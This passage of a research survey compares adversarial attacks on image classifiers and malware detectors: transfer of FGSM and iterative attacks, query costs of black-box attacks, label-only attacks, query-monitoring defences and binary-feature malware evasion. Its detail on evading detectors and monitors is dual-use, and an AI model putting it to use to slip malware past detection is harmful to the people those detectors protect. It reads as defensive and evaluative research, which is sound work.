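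On MNIST, which attack was stronger depended on the source network, even when the target stayed the same. The PGD-trained network kept 96.8% accuracy on FGSM images and 96.0% on PGD images when both came from a copy of itself. When the images came from a network of a different design, it kept 95.4% on FGSM images and 96.4% on PGD images. These differences are small but consistent with overfitting to the source.

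### Attacking several models at once

If iterative attacks overfit one source model, computing them on several should help them transfer, just as more training data helps a model generalize. Dong and colleagues averaged the raw output scores of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the resulting perturbations on a fourth network.

| Network left out | FGSM | Basic iterative method | With momentum |
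|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

The ranking of FGSM and the basic iterative method reversed for all four targets. With a single source, FGSM had fooled Inception v3 33% to 35% of the time and the basic iterative method 27% to 38%. Adding sources raised FGSM's success rate by about 11 percentage points and the iterative method's by at least 34. FGSM fooled the three source networks only 55.7% of the time in this test, so poor transfer does not explain all of its failures.

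The advantage did not hold in every setting. In a variant that limited the overall length of the change and used six source networks, FGSM's counterpart succeeded slightly more often against ResNet-152 than the basic iterative method did (46.6% versus 44.7%). The momentum method again did far better than either, at 81.4%.

An attacker who uses several models needs more suitable networks and must compute more gradients. Ten steps on three networks take 30 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM on a single network.

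### Whether the advice still holds

A narrow form of the 2016 comparison still holds, but the advice drawn from it no longer does. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. They computed the attacks on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative methods, then tested them on seven other ordinary networks and five defences.

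| Attack | Success on the source | Average success on the 12 other targets |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| Iterative method with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |

FGSM beat the basic iterative method on all 12 targets. The benchmark's averages show a smaller gap, 30.3% to 27.7%, because they include the source network, where the iterative method is almost certain to succeed.

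The momentum attack beat FGSM on 11 of the 12 targets, but by only 4.4 points on average, far less than in 2017. Several of the new targets were hard for all three attacks. Four were vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and differ considerably from ResNet-50. Momentum attacks computed on ResNet-50 alone fooled them 23% of the time on average, compared with 54% for attacks computed on four networks at once.

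Newer iterative methods do much better from a single source model. The strongest in the benchmark, OPS, had an average success rate of 90% on the 12 other targets. Such methods typically combine gradients from many altered copies of the image at every step, so ten steps can require far more than ten gradients. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report this added computation, which success rates at a fixed number of steps don't show.

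*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks on medical images at the same five budgets and found no real difference in transfer between one-step and iterative attacks. Every attack computed on a single network succeeded on other networks between 80.5% and 81.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the attacks transfer equally well, because the networks had trained on ImageNet but not on the medical images, and so probably misclassified many of these images without any attack. Attacks computed on several networks reached 92.3%, but the sources seem to have included the target itself, which would make that figure partly a white-box result.

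Ten steps may also be too few for a fair test. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) runs attacks without momentum for 200 steps at a smaller budget of 4/255, because stopping at ten can understate what many of them can achieve. It runs momentum attacks for ten steps, since they transfer less well with more steps.

Attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer need longer runs. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested one on six commercial models that accept both images and text. Average success rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, then fell to 82.5% after 400 and rose to 84.5% after 500.

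*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, recommends comparing attacks at equal running time rather than at an equal number of steps. It found that more steps help most attacks, though not always, and that an attacker cannot know the best stopping point in advance. Finding it by trial and error on the target would use up the queries that transfer is meant to save.

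## What iteration costs in queries

An attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient with one forward and one backward pass, however many features the input has. An attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs cannot run the backward pass and has to estimate the gradient by comparing outputs for different inputs.

### Estimating a gradient from answers

The most direct way to estimate the gradient is one feature at a time. The attacker queries with the feature raised by a small amount h, queries again with it lowered by h from its original value, and divides the difference between the two losses by 2h. This two-sided difference takes two queries per feature. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries and ten steps take 61,440. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so one gradient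 takes about 301,000 queries.

A one-sided estimate of the slope compares each nudged input with the original. It needs about half as many queries as a two-sided estimate, which nudges each feature in both directions, but it is less accurate where the loss curves. For example, if the loss is x + x², the true slope at 0 is 1. With a step of h = 0.1, the one-sided estimate is 1.1 and the two-sided estimate is exactly 1. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each slope, so this error matters mainly for features whose slope is close to zero.

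Attackers can save far more by accepting a rough estimate. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe a widely used estimator that changes all the features at once in a random direction u and measures how fast the loss f changes along it. It repeats this for m directions and averages the results:

estimated gradient = average of u × (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ

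Here μ is a small distance. Each step takes m + 1 queries, whatever the number of features. With 50 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, a step takes 51 queries instead of 6,144. However, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.13, an angle of 83 degrees. The step still tends to go the right way, but most of its length contributes nothing. Bandits, a later attack of this type, improves the estimate by reusing information from earlier steps and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes.

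### Searching without a gradient

Random search attacks do not need the gradient. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, tries random square patches of colour and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class. SimBA picks one direction at a time from a fixed set, takes a step along it, and tries the opposite way if that does not help.

An attacker who estimates the full gradient measures thousands of slopes before changing the image. In random search, any query can bring progress and the attack ends as soon as the label changes, so the attacker can succeed without learning most of the slopes.

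An attacker with access to other models can reduce the count further, since a perturbation computed on them needs only one query if it also fools the target. *SoK* tested an attacker who had four other models, submitted a candidate computed on them, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which the candidate failed. The average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, and the success rate stayed at 100%. If the remaining images were at least as hard as average, the first candidate must have worked on about 95% of the images or more.

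When Square Attack could use the four models in the same test, it needed less than a tenth of the 1,242 queries that ODS-RGF averaged. ODS-RGF uses those models to choose its search directions, and it had looked better in an earlier comparison where Square Attack could not use them. Query counts are therefore comparable only between attackers with the same resources.

### How many queries recent attacks take

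In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) compared three attacks that use the classifier's scores. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence. They attacked all 9,498 test images that it classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The averages and medians cover successful attacks only.

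| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

Krone and colleagues propose the RIBA attack. Even SimBA averages less than 4% of the 6,144 queries that a single two-sided gradient estimate would take. Iteration is therefore practical on an undefended classifier of small images, as long as the attacker doesn't need accurate gradients.

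Larger images are harder to attack. Against Inception v3, an ImageNet network, SimBA's success rate fell to 84.8% and its average query count rose to 1,567, even with a larger perturbation budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, found much wider differences between attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, using 100 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also tested a modification that soon switches from only lowering the correct class's score to raising the score of whichever wrong class is ahead. They reasoned that, with a thousand classes, the probability taken from the correct class can otherwise spread over many wrong classes without any of them becoming the top prediction.

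| Attack | Limit in iterations | Standard version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 5,000 | 25% | 24% |
| SimBA | 10,000 | 43% | 70% |
| Square Attack | 10,000 | 81% | 94% |

Success ranged from about 25% to 94%, but the attacks ran under different limits. Tariolle and Yger counted iterations, not queries. SimBA sometimes tries both directions, so it averages 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration and could use 14,000 to 15,000 in total. Bandits was allowed half as many iterations as the other attacks. Square Attack was weaker than usual because Tariolle and Yger deliberately replaced its normal loss, which already follows the leading wrong class. In a separate test with 15,000 iterations, Square Attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with its normal loss and 85.0% with the replacement.

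A higher query limit does not always help. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the attack succeeded within 100 iterations or not at all for most of the 50 images. It succeeded later on only nine or ten, so more queries would have changed few outcomes.

The success rate can depend as much on the target as on the attack. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) gave Square Attack about 500 queries per image and a very large perturbation budget of 0.25. It succeeded on 98% of ImageNet images against a ResNet-50 and 26% against a vision transformer.

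### When only the label comes back

All these attacks need scores. If an attacker lowers the first feature of the toy spam message by 0.01, the probability of spam falls from 0.711 to 0.707, which gives the attacker the slope. If the filter returns only a label, it returns "spam" before and after the change, and the attacker learns almost nothing.

Label-only attacks usually start with an input that already gets a wrong label, such as a picture of something else, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. They use queries to find where the label changes and to reduce the remaining difference from the original.

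An attack that starts from a misclassified image can succeed easily, so its success rate means little without the size of the change. Chistyakova and Pautov tested five label-only attacks on the ResNet-50 with about 500 queries per image, and all five succeeded on every image. But the average size of the largest pixel change ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 on the 0-to-1 scale, or roughly 5 to 18 times the usual budget of 8/255. The smallest changes came from their own method, which starts from the original image and searches on a substitute model trained on the target's outputs.

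With the same number of queries, attacks that see the classifier's scores succeed far more often than attacks that see only its label. For attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class, *SoK* gives a success rate of 20% for the best label-only attack at 10,000 queries, compared with nearly 100% for attacks that see every score.

Many commercial services fall between these two cases, returning scores for only the most likely classes. *SoK* adapted Square Attack to use just the top score and allowed it up to 100,000 queries. Over most of that range, it did worse than a label-only attack that ignored the score. The top score cannot be less informative than the label alone, so this result probably reflects how little work researchers have done on attacks that use the top score, and an operator would be unwise to rely on it.

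### What fewer queries cost

An attack on a text classifier can save queries by removing larger pieces of text when it searches for the important words. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, studied attacks that fool text classifiers by replacing words. A common approach removes each word in turn to see which one matters most to the classifier. The film reviews in their IMDB dataset average 215 words, so this takes about 215 queries before the attacker replaces anything. Their method removes whole sentences or segments first, then narrows the search within the most important one.

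They summarise the result as a quarter or less of the queries of two earlier attacks, PWWS and CLARE, with two to four times as much of the text changed. The individual results vary more than that. These are for a classifier called DistilBERT, and the query averages again cover successes only:

| Texts | Attack | Average queries | Text changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | CLARE | 29,460 | 1% | 100% |
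| Film reviews | PWWS | 1,498 | 5% | 100% |
| Film reviews | New method, by sentence | 362 | 9% | 98% |
| News items | CLARE | 8,113 | 8% | 97% |
| News items | PWWS | 338 | 20% | 62% |
| News items | New method, by segment | 138 | 28% | 72% |

On film reviews, the new method used about a quarter as many queries as PWWS and changed nearly twice as much text. On the shorter news items, it used 41% as many queries and changed 1.4 times as much text. CLARE made the smallest changes in both cases but used more than 50 times as many queries as the new method. A text with more than a quarter of its words changed is more likely to look odd to a reader, which a query count does not measure.

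Attacks can also replace some queries with computation. RIBA trains a small network on the answers received so far to predict how well a new perturbation would work. For every query, it updates this network 40 times and the source of its perturbations 120 times. It averages 107 queries per CIFAR-10 image, or about 17,000 updates.

Two attacks with similar query counts can take very different amounts of time. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that cover about 2% of an image with visible marks or patches, all run on the same hardware against a ResNet-50.

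| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

IMPACT used nearly the same number of queries as STROKE but took about 100 times as long. It also took 29 times as long as Patch-RS, which used almost twice as many queries. *SoK* recommends reporting local running time alongside query counts for this reason. For programs and documents, each query can also require building a file and checking that it still works.

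### How averages mislead

The average number of queries depends on how a paper counts failed attacks. Krone et al. and Belde et al. exclude them, while Gupta et al. count each failure as if it had used the full query limit.

In an invented example, two attacks are run on the same ten images with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on four images after 100 queries each and fails on the other six. Attack B also succeeds on those four after 100 queries each, succeeds on five more after 600 each, and fails on one.

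| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Average queries, successes only | 100 | 378 |
| Median queries, successes only | 100 | 600 |
| Average queries, failures counted as 1,000 | 640 | 440 |
| Total queries divided by successes | 1,600 | 489 |

Attack B does at least as well as attack A on every image, but its average query count is much higher when only successes are counted, because it solves hard images that attack A gives up on. The queries attack A uses on those images are left out of its average.

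Belde and colleagues report that one of their baseline attacks averaged 484 queries per success and succeeded on 98% of texts when it could replace any number of words. When it could replace only three words, the average fell to 32 queries and the success rate fell to 13%.

A median over successes has the same problem. In Tariolle and Yger's 15,000-iteration test, their modification raised the success rate of Square Attack with the replacement loss from 85% to 98%. The median also rose, from 335 to 756 iterations, because the newly solved images took more iterations. To compare speed alone, they also averaged over only the images that both versions solved.

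Counting each failure as using the full query limit corrects this bias but makes the average depend on the limit. If the limit in the invented case were 10,000 and no more attacks succeeded, the averages would become 6,040 for attack A and 1,340 for attack B. Gupta and colleagues list results for an older patch attack, TPA, that show this effect. When the limit rose from 5,000 to 10,000, TPA's success rate increased from 38% to 51% and its average number of queries from 3,519 to 5,705, although it had not become less efficient on the images it could already solve.

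Including failed attacks in the average query count makes little difference when almost every attack succeeds. Counting SimBA's few failures on CIFAR-10 at 10,000 queries each would raise its average only from 233 to about 252. But at a success rate of 25% or 43%, an average over successes covers only the images that were easy to attack.

Papers also define success differently. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, found that only some papers require an attack to succeed within a query limit, and only some limit the size of the change. The most informative result is a curve of success rate against query limit at a fixed perturbation budget, which needs no rule for including failed attacks in an average.

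### What an operator can do

The simplest defence is to limit how many queries a user can make, or to charge for them. At 1,000 queries a day, the 61,440 queries needed for ten exact gradient steps would take two months. But the average successful attack in the CIFAR-10 comparison would finish on the first day, so a limit generous enough for ordinary customers may not stop it. Limits also don't work when attackers run the classifier on their own hardware, even if encryption hides its parameters.

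Another option is to return less information. Returning only labels makes attacks much harder within a fixed query budget, but legitimate users also lose the scores, which they may need to decide when to trust an answer.

Some defences therefore still return scores but alter them. The method of Javeri and colleagues leaves the top class unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images stays the same. It also limits the total change to the probabilities and, within that limit, chooses scores whose apparent slope points away from the true one. If a change to an image lowers the correct class's probability from 0.90 to 0.89 but the service returns 0.91, an attacker using random search will discard a useful change.

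Other defences randomise the scores. Javeri and colleagues think random noise gives only limited protection. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) also acknowledges that its own method, which multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random number, can return misleadingly high or low confidence. This matters wherever people act only on confident answers.

Defenses that alter scores have no effect on attacks that don't use them. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which changes the gap between the top two scores, states that it neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks. These defenses amount to deliberate gradient masking. At best, they make the scores no more useful to the attacker than labels alone.

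Because iterative attacks need many queries, defenders can look for them by monitoring the queries a classifier receives. Successive queries in an attack are usually small variations on one input, a pattern that is rare in ordinary traffic. Blacklight, an established detection system, compares the fingerprints of each new query with stored fingerprints of earlier queries and flags the new query if they overlap too much.

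Checking only for similar queries causes false alarms, because a fixed camera also produces long series of nearly identical pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a second check, which tests whether the classifier's score for the original class depends on the earlier scores in a series of similar queries. In an attack it usually does, because each query builds on previous answers. The operator can use this check even if users receive only labels, because the operator still sees the scores.

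They tested the system on three label-only and two score-based attacks, mixing the first 50 queries of each attack into thousands of ordinary images and camera stills. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| System | Attack queries caught, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries caught, ImageNet | False alarms, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
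| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but made it miss a third of the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and nearly half on ImageNet. The second check avoided most of that trade-off. The remaining false alarms on ImageNet came from harmless pictures with overlapping backgrounds.

A false-alarm rate of 6% could still be too high. If one query in a thousand belonged to an attack, the operator would get about 60 false alarms for every real alarm. But the test contained an unusually large share of camera stills, so a service with more varied traffic might have fewer false alarms.

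Monitoring also has to catch attacks quickly. Lee and colleagues' system identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Half of RIBA's successful attacks on CIFAR-10 took 50 queries or fewer, which leaves a narrow margin, and Lee and colleagues did not test RIBA. The margin is much wider for label-only attacks, which according to Lee and colleagues often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. Returning only labels can therefore make monitoring more useful, because it forces the attacker to send more queries.

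## Steps over features that are present or absent

Many malware detectors use features that are either present or absent. A typical feature is 1 if a program calls a particular operating system function and 0 if it does not. The feature has no values in between, so an attacker can only change it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The usual perturbation budget limits the largest change to any feature, which doesn't help when features are only present or absent. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) point out in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* that the largest change is always 1 if any feature changes. Researchers instead limit the number of changed features, or set no limit.

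The linear approximation also tends to be less accurate when flipping a feature, because a change from 0 to 1 is about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255.

### The permitted versions of a vector

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) let the attacker add features but not remove them, because removing a function call could break the program. A permitted vector still may not correspond to a working program. In their example with three features, a program with the vector [1,0,0] has four permitted versions: [1,0,0] itself, [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. A program with the vector [0,1,1] has only two, [0,1,1] itself and [1,1,1].

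Each absent feature doubles the number of permitted versions of a program. The detector in their experiments used 22,761 features, so a program with 100 of them has 2^22,661 versions, far too many to check.

The gradient can still guide the search, because a neural network can process values between 0 and 1 even though no real program has them. The attacker uses the gradient to rank the absent features by how much adding each one would help. Each addition can change this ranking in a deeper network, but not in a linear detector with two classes.

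### Small steps and rounding

Two of the four methods that Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested treat the features as continuous while they search. Each step moves every feature's value by 0.02 in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the value between 0 and 1. After 50 steps, each method rounds every value to 0 or 1 and restores any original feature that has disappeared.

A single step of 0.02 would usually change nothing, because 0.02 rounds back to 0. Fifty steps in the same direction move a feature from 0 to 1. One step of size 1 would also change the feature after rounding, but it would use only the gradient at the starting point. Al-Dujaili and colleagues wanted steps small enough to follow the gradient accurately, and enough of them to reach other permitted vectors.

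The two methods differ only in how they round. Deterministic rounding uses one fixed threshold, usually 0.5. Randomised rounding draws a separate random threshold for each feature, so a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with 70% probability. The table shows what happens to an absent feature, assuming its value never falls below 0 before rounding.

| Steps up | Steps down | Final value | Deterministic rounding | Chance of becoming 1 under randomised rounding |
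|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 2% |
| 37 | 13 | 0.48 | 0 | 48% |
| 38 | 12 | 0.52 | 1 | 52% |
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 100% |

With thousands of features, a single small step can have some effect under randomised rounding. If the step raised 10,000 absent features to 0.02, about 200 of them would become 1, but which ones would be random.

Rounding can also spoil a good search. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020), in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*, warn that the loss at the in-between values may be a poor guide to the loss after rounding. Suppose the attacker starts from [1,0,0], and the loss is b + c − 1.5bc, where b and c are the two absent features. The four permitted versions have these losses:

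| Vector | Loss |
|---|---|
| [1,0,0] | 0 |
| [1,1,0] | 1 |
| [1,0,1] | 1 |
| [1,1,1] | 0.5 |

The loss is highest, at 1, when the attacker adds just one of the two features. At the start, the gradient is positive for both, so one step of size 1 adds both and reaches a loss of 0.5. Fifty steps of 0.02 raise both values together to 0.68. Deterministic rounding then turns both into 1, which gives the same vector as the single step, so the 49 extra gradient computations don't increase the loss. Randomised rounding adds exactly one feature about 44% of the time. An attacker who adds one feature and then recomputes the gradient always reaches a loss of 1, because the gradient for the other feature has become negative.

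### Attacks on an undefended detector

The other two methods of Al-Dujaili and colleagues avoid rounding by making whole changes at every step. One changes every feature whose gradient value is at least as large as the typical (root-mean-square) value. The other changes only the feature with the largest gradient value.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues attacked a small feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons each. They used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless Windows programs and kept 3,800 of each for testing. Without any attack, the network missed 8.1% of the malicious programs. All four attack methods took 50 steps.

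The two rounding methods and the method that changes many features per step each evaded the network 99.7% of the time. The method that changes one feature per step did so 41.7% of the time. These rates cover all the malicious test vectors, including the 8.1% that the network missed without any attack.

Every method took the same number of steps, so this comparison does not show the effect of iteration. The methods differed in how many features they could change. In 50 steps, the one-feature method can change at most 50 of the 22,761 features, while the others can change thousands. Running the one-feature method for longer would not have separated the effect of steps from the effect of changes, because more steps would also have meant more changes.

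The limit of 50 changes may not explain the low rate either. Al-Dujaili and colleagues also tested an older method by Grosse and colleagues that, too, adds one feature at a time, and it reached 99.7%. This older method chooses features by their effect on the network's "harmless" output instead of on the loss. That difference may matter more than the number of features added per step.

None of these results shows how well a single large step would have worked. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from image classifiers. It limited the number of changed inputs and found that training against a one-step attack failed mainly because the attack changed the wrong locations, not because it changed them by the wrong amount. When features are 0 or 1, the attacker can choose only which ones to change.

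### The 2019 comparison

Podschwadt and Takabi also tested the four methods on two sets of Android apps: Drebin, a widely used collection, with the 500 most informative features, and a set of 398 apps described by 330 permissions. The table gives evasion rates on undefended networks and, for Drebin, the average number of features changed.

| Attack | Drebin | Permissions | Features changed, Drebin |
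|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 11.7% | 0 |
| Small steps, deterministic rounding | 15.0% | 100% | 7.16 |
| Small steps, randomised rounding | 15.0% | 100% | 7.16 |
| Many features per step | 5.6% | 11.7% | 1.14 |
| One feature per step | 12.7% | 13.7% | 1.26 |
| Grosse's method | 32.8% | 100% | 1.89 |

Podschwadt and Takabi concluded that the iterative variants of FGSM were the most effective and that the choice of rounding mattered little. The first conclusion holds only among the four methods from 2018, because Grosse's method did more than twice as well on Drebin while changing about a quarter as many features. We also cannot tell from their comparison what iteration added, because all four methods were iterative and they did not test single-step FGSM.

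The ranking also differs from the one in 2018. The method that changes many features per step had evaded the Windows detector almost every time, but it achieved nothing on either set of Android apps. The permissions test set contained only about 50 malicious apps, so the two-point difference between no attack and the one-feature method is a single app.

The two rounding rules may have given identical results because most values had already reached 0 or 1 by the end of the search, so both rules produced the same vector. Rounding matters much more for attacks that stop at values between 0 and 1. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested one such attack on an Android malware detector with 10,000 features. The attack, called CW, looks for the change of smallest overall length. Against the undefended network, it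 succeeded 100% of the time with their own rounding rule and 49% of the time with the better of the two standard rules.

They explain that CW makes many small fractional changes and stops just past the class boundary, so rounding can easily undo those changes. PGD pushes further. Against a network trained with randomised rounding, CW succeeded 68% of the time after rounding, while two versions of PGD succeeded 85% and 89%. Podschwadt and Takabi's finding on rounding therefore applies to attacks that push features a long way, not to gradient attacks in general.

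### Training against one method and facing another

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also trained a separate network against each attack and tested it against all the others. These are the evasion rates:

| Training | Deterministic rounding | Randomised rounding | Many features per step | One feature per step | Grosse's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
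| Deterministic rounding | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Randomised rounding | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Many features per step | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| One feature per step | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse's method | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Training against the one-feature method gave almost no protection against other attacks. Similarly, the image networks trained on a single-step attack resisted only that attack. The one-featureattack used in training took 50 steps, so an iterative attack can evidently be too narrow to train on as well.

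Randomised rounding gave the best protection. It held evasion to 7% or less against all four of the paper's own methods, but the outside method still succeeded 35% of the time. It also raised false alarms from 8.2% to 11.8% of harmless programs.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of malicious vectors used in training. Over the whole of training, randomised rounding produced about four times as many distinct malicious vectors as ordinary training did, while the one-feature method added almost none. The explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because the comparison covers only six networks.

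A follow-up, *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware* (Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018), gives a reason to doubt the lowest figures. It tracked the loss for a malicious program as the attack with randomised rounding ran against the network trained on that attack. The steps raised the loss, but the values stayed below the rounding threshold, so the final rounding set the changes back to 0.

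Verwer and colleagues later found many harmful vectors that this attack misses. They used the same 22,761 features and again trained a network with randomised rounding. The attack used in training evaded the network 8.0% of the time. Three versions of a new search, which uses the gradient but considers only whole changes, evaded it between 42% and 64% of the time.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi found similar weaknesses in Android detectors with an attack designed for binary features. The table gives the attack's success rate for different limits on how many features it can change.

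| Training | At most 10 changes | At most 50 changes | No limit | Median changes | False alarms without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 3.1% |
| Randomised rounding | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 | 6.5% |
| Mixture of attacks | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 | 9.6% |

Adversarial training made the attacker change more features but hardly prevented evasion when there was no limit on the number of changes. The attack ran for 10,000 steps, compared with 50 in the 2018 tests, but the attack method and the data also differed, so the extra steps may not be why it was stronger.

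The defence in the last row, from *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020), trains the network on whichever of several iterative attacks does the most damage to each example. Li and Li likewise found it more robust than training with randomised rounding, but none of their networks withstood attacks that imitate harmless apps or attacks that repeatedly combine several methods.

### Attacks on an unknown defence

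In the tests described so far, the attacker knew the network's parameters. Verwer and colleagues also report on a competition in which teams submitted altered vectors without knowing the defences they would face. Two of the four submitted attacks evaded an undefended network 94% and 100% of the time, but neither ever evaded any of the five submitted defences. Those defences missed between 5% and 11% of the unaltered malicious programs, so the unaltered programs evaded them more often than these two attacks did.

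Verwer and colleagues suggest that many of the altered vectors were so unusual that any defended network would reject them, such as a vector containing only 1s. An attack with no limit on additions can produce such vectors easily, and an undefended network may still label them harmless.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

If the attacker can only add features, a defender can rule out this kind of evasion by design. Two teams in the competition submitted networks with no negative weights, so adding a feature could never lower the maliciousness score. Three white-box attacks did not change the two networks' evasion rates, which were 5.4% and 10.8% with or without an attack. The number of steps makes no difference against such a network, because no added feature raises the loss.

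The drawback is that harmless features can no longer lower a program's malware score. The two networks had F1 scores, which combine missed malware and false alarms, of about 0.88 on unaltered programs, compared with 0.91 for the undefended network. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on the same property. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites an earlier detector of this type whose detection rate was about 13% lower, and proposes a design intended to avoid that loss. The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker who can remove or disguise a feature may still lower the score.

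## When the result must be a working file

Most of the attacks on binary features altered a feature vector without building a file from it, so their success rates do not show how many working files they could have produced.

### How files and vectors relate

A detector maps a file to a feature vector and then classifies the vector. As *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out, malware experts write the feature mapping, while the classifier is usually a general-purpose model. The classifier's gradient shows which features to change, but not how to change the file.

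Suppose a mapping describes a text message by its number of words, letters and capital letters. The messages "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" share the vector (3, 11, 0), so a vector can describe more than one message. The vector (5, 3, 0) matches no message, because five words need at least five letters. Adding the word "Paris" to either message raises all three numbers, so the sender cannot raise the word count alone.

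These problems mostly don't arise with pictures. An attacker can set every pixel independently, so almost any vector in the valid range corresponds to a picture once its values are whole numbers.

Detectors that watch a program while it runs add another difficulty, because the same program can behave differently on each run and so produce several vectors. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) attacked such detectors and succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on recorded behaviour, but 57% to 99% when the altered program ran again.

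### Four kinds of constraint

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four kinds of constraint on an attack that must produce a real object:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. An attack on a picture can set each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255, while an attack on a program may be able to add content but not remove any.
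- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this as passing a chosen set of tests.
- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically, and some researchers have asked experts to judge the results.
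- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives whatever happens to the object before classification, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Researchers who test only the classifier can easily overlook preprocessing. Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks on pictures, sound, text, documents and programs, and six of the attacks either did not consider preprocessing or could not withstand it. One attack on PDF documents depended on whether a file contained font objects, which the detector had wrongly learned to treat as evidence. A defender can easily remove such a feature, which makes the attack ineffective.

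Studies also differ in how thoroughly they test whether altered programs still behave like the originals. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each altered app on an emulator, which would reveal serious damage but not every change in behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues ran each program several times before and after the attack and found the original behaviour intact in 89% of cases. They regard this as a lower bound, since some of the differences may have been ordinary variation between runs. Other researchers use only types of change that should be harmless by design, and test each type instead of every altered file.

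### Side-effect features

Meeting these constraints can change features that the attacker did not intend to change. If an attacker adds a function call to a program, the call needs valid parameters and supporting code, which have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. The vector of the finished file is

x + δ + η

where x is the original vector, δ is the intended change and η is the side effects.

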